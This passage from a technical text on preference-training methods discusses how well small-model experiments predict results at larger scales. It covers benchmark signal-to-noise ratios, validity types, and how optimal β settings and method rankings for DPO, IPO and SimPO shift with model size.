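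Small-model results also predict large-model results better on some benchmarks than on others. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, used models with 60 to 750 million parameters to predict how 25 datasets would rank at 1 billion parameters. They defined a benchmark's signal as the gap between the best and worst models' scores, and its noise as the variation in score between the last few checkpoints of one run, both divided by the average score. The ratio of signal to noise predicted how often the small models ranked a pair of datasets correctly, with a correlation of 0.79 across benchmarks, but neither measure did so alone.

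A rough version of this ratio explains the chat results of Gorbatovski and colleagues. On AlpacaEval 2, the gap between the best and worst methods was about twice the standard error at 3 billion parameters and about nine times at 8 billion. An experimenter can calculate the ratio before trusting a ranking. To reduce the noise, Heineman and colleagues recommend averaging over several late checkpoints, which takes no extra training. In preference training, this works only if the checkpoints precede overoptimization.

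### What carries over to larger models

Even careful experiments on small models cannot show whether their results hold at larger sizes. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (König, Pawelczyk and colleagues, 2026) explains why using types of validity from the social sciences. Statistical validity is whether an estimate is reliable, and running more seeds improves it. Internal validity is whether the treatment caused the difference, which a controlled experiment can establish. External validity is whether the result holds for the model of interest, and only further runs at a larger scale can test it. Construct validity, whether the measurement captures the intended quality, is a separate problem, which Li's strict and flexible scores illustrate.

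Some findings need less of this testing than others. Algebraic results, such as the KL divergence of best-of-N or the way $\beta$ enters SimPO's weights, hold at any model size. There is also some evidence that the shapes of curves carry over between sizes. Gorbatovski and colleagues plotted win rate against the ratio of learning rate to $\beta$, and each method's curve looked much the same at 3 and 8 billion parameters, apart from a small sideways shift. The earlier overoptimization experiments with DPO also showed a rise and fall at several sizes, although the largest model declined little under IPO. A failure found in a small model, such as collapse into repeated text, is worth looking for in a larger one but may be milder or absent there.

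The best settings carry over less well between model sizes. In the tuned comparison, DPO's best $\beta$ on chat fell from 0.01 at 3 billion parameters to 0.003 at 8 billion. On mathematics, IPO's best $\beta$ fell tenfold between 7 and 14 billion parameters. The task matters as much as the size, because the same 3-billion-parameter Llama did best with a DPO $\beta$ of 0.05 on summaries, compared with 0.01 on chat. Someone who copies a small model's settings to a large one could reject a good method because the settings don't suit the larger model.

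Rankings are the least reliable, but they can still help developers decide which methods to try at full size. Wang and colleagues measure how far a developer would fall short of the best method by training the small model's top few methods at full size and keeping the best of them. Of the eight loss functions compared on chat, DPO scored highest at 3 billion parameters but fell 1.4 points short of the best method at 8 billion. A method picked at random would have fallen 3.1 points short on average. Training the small model's top two, DPO and IPO, at 8 billion parameters would have cut the shortfall to less than 0.1 points. This result was partly luck, because the scores at 3 billion were so close, and it required separate tuning at both sizes.
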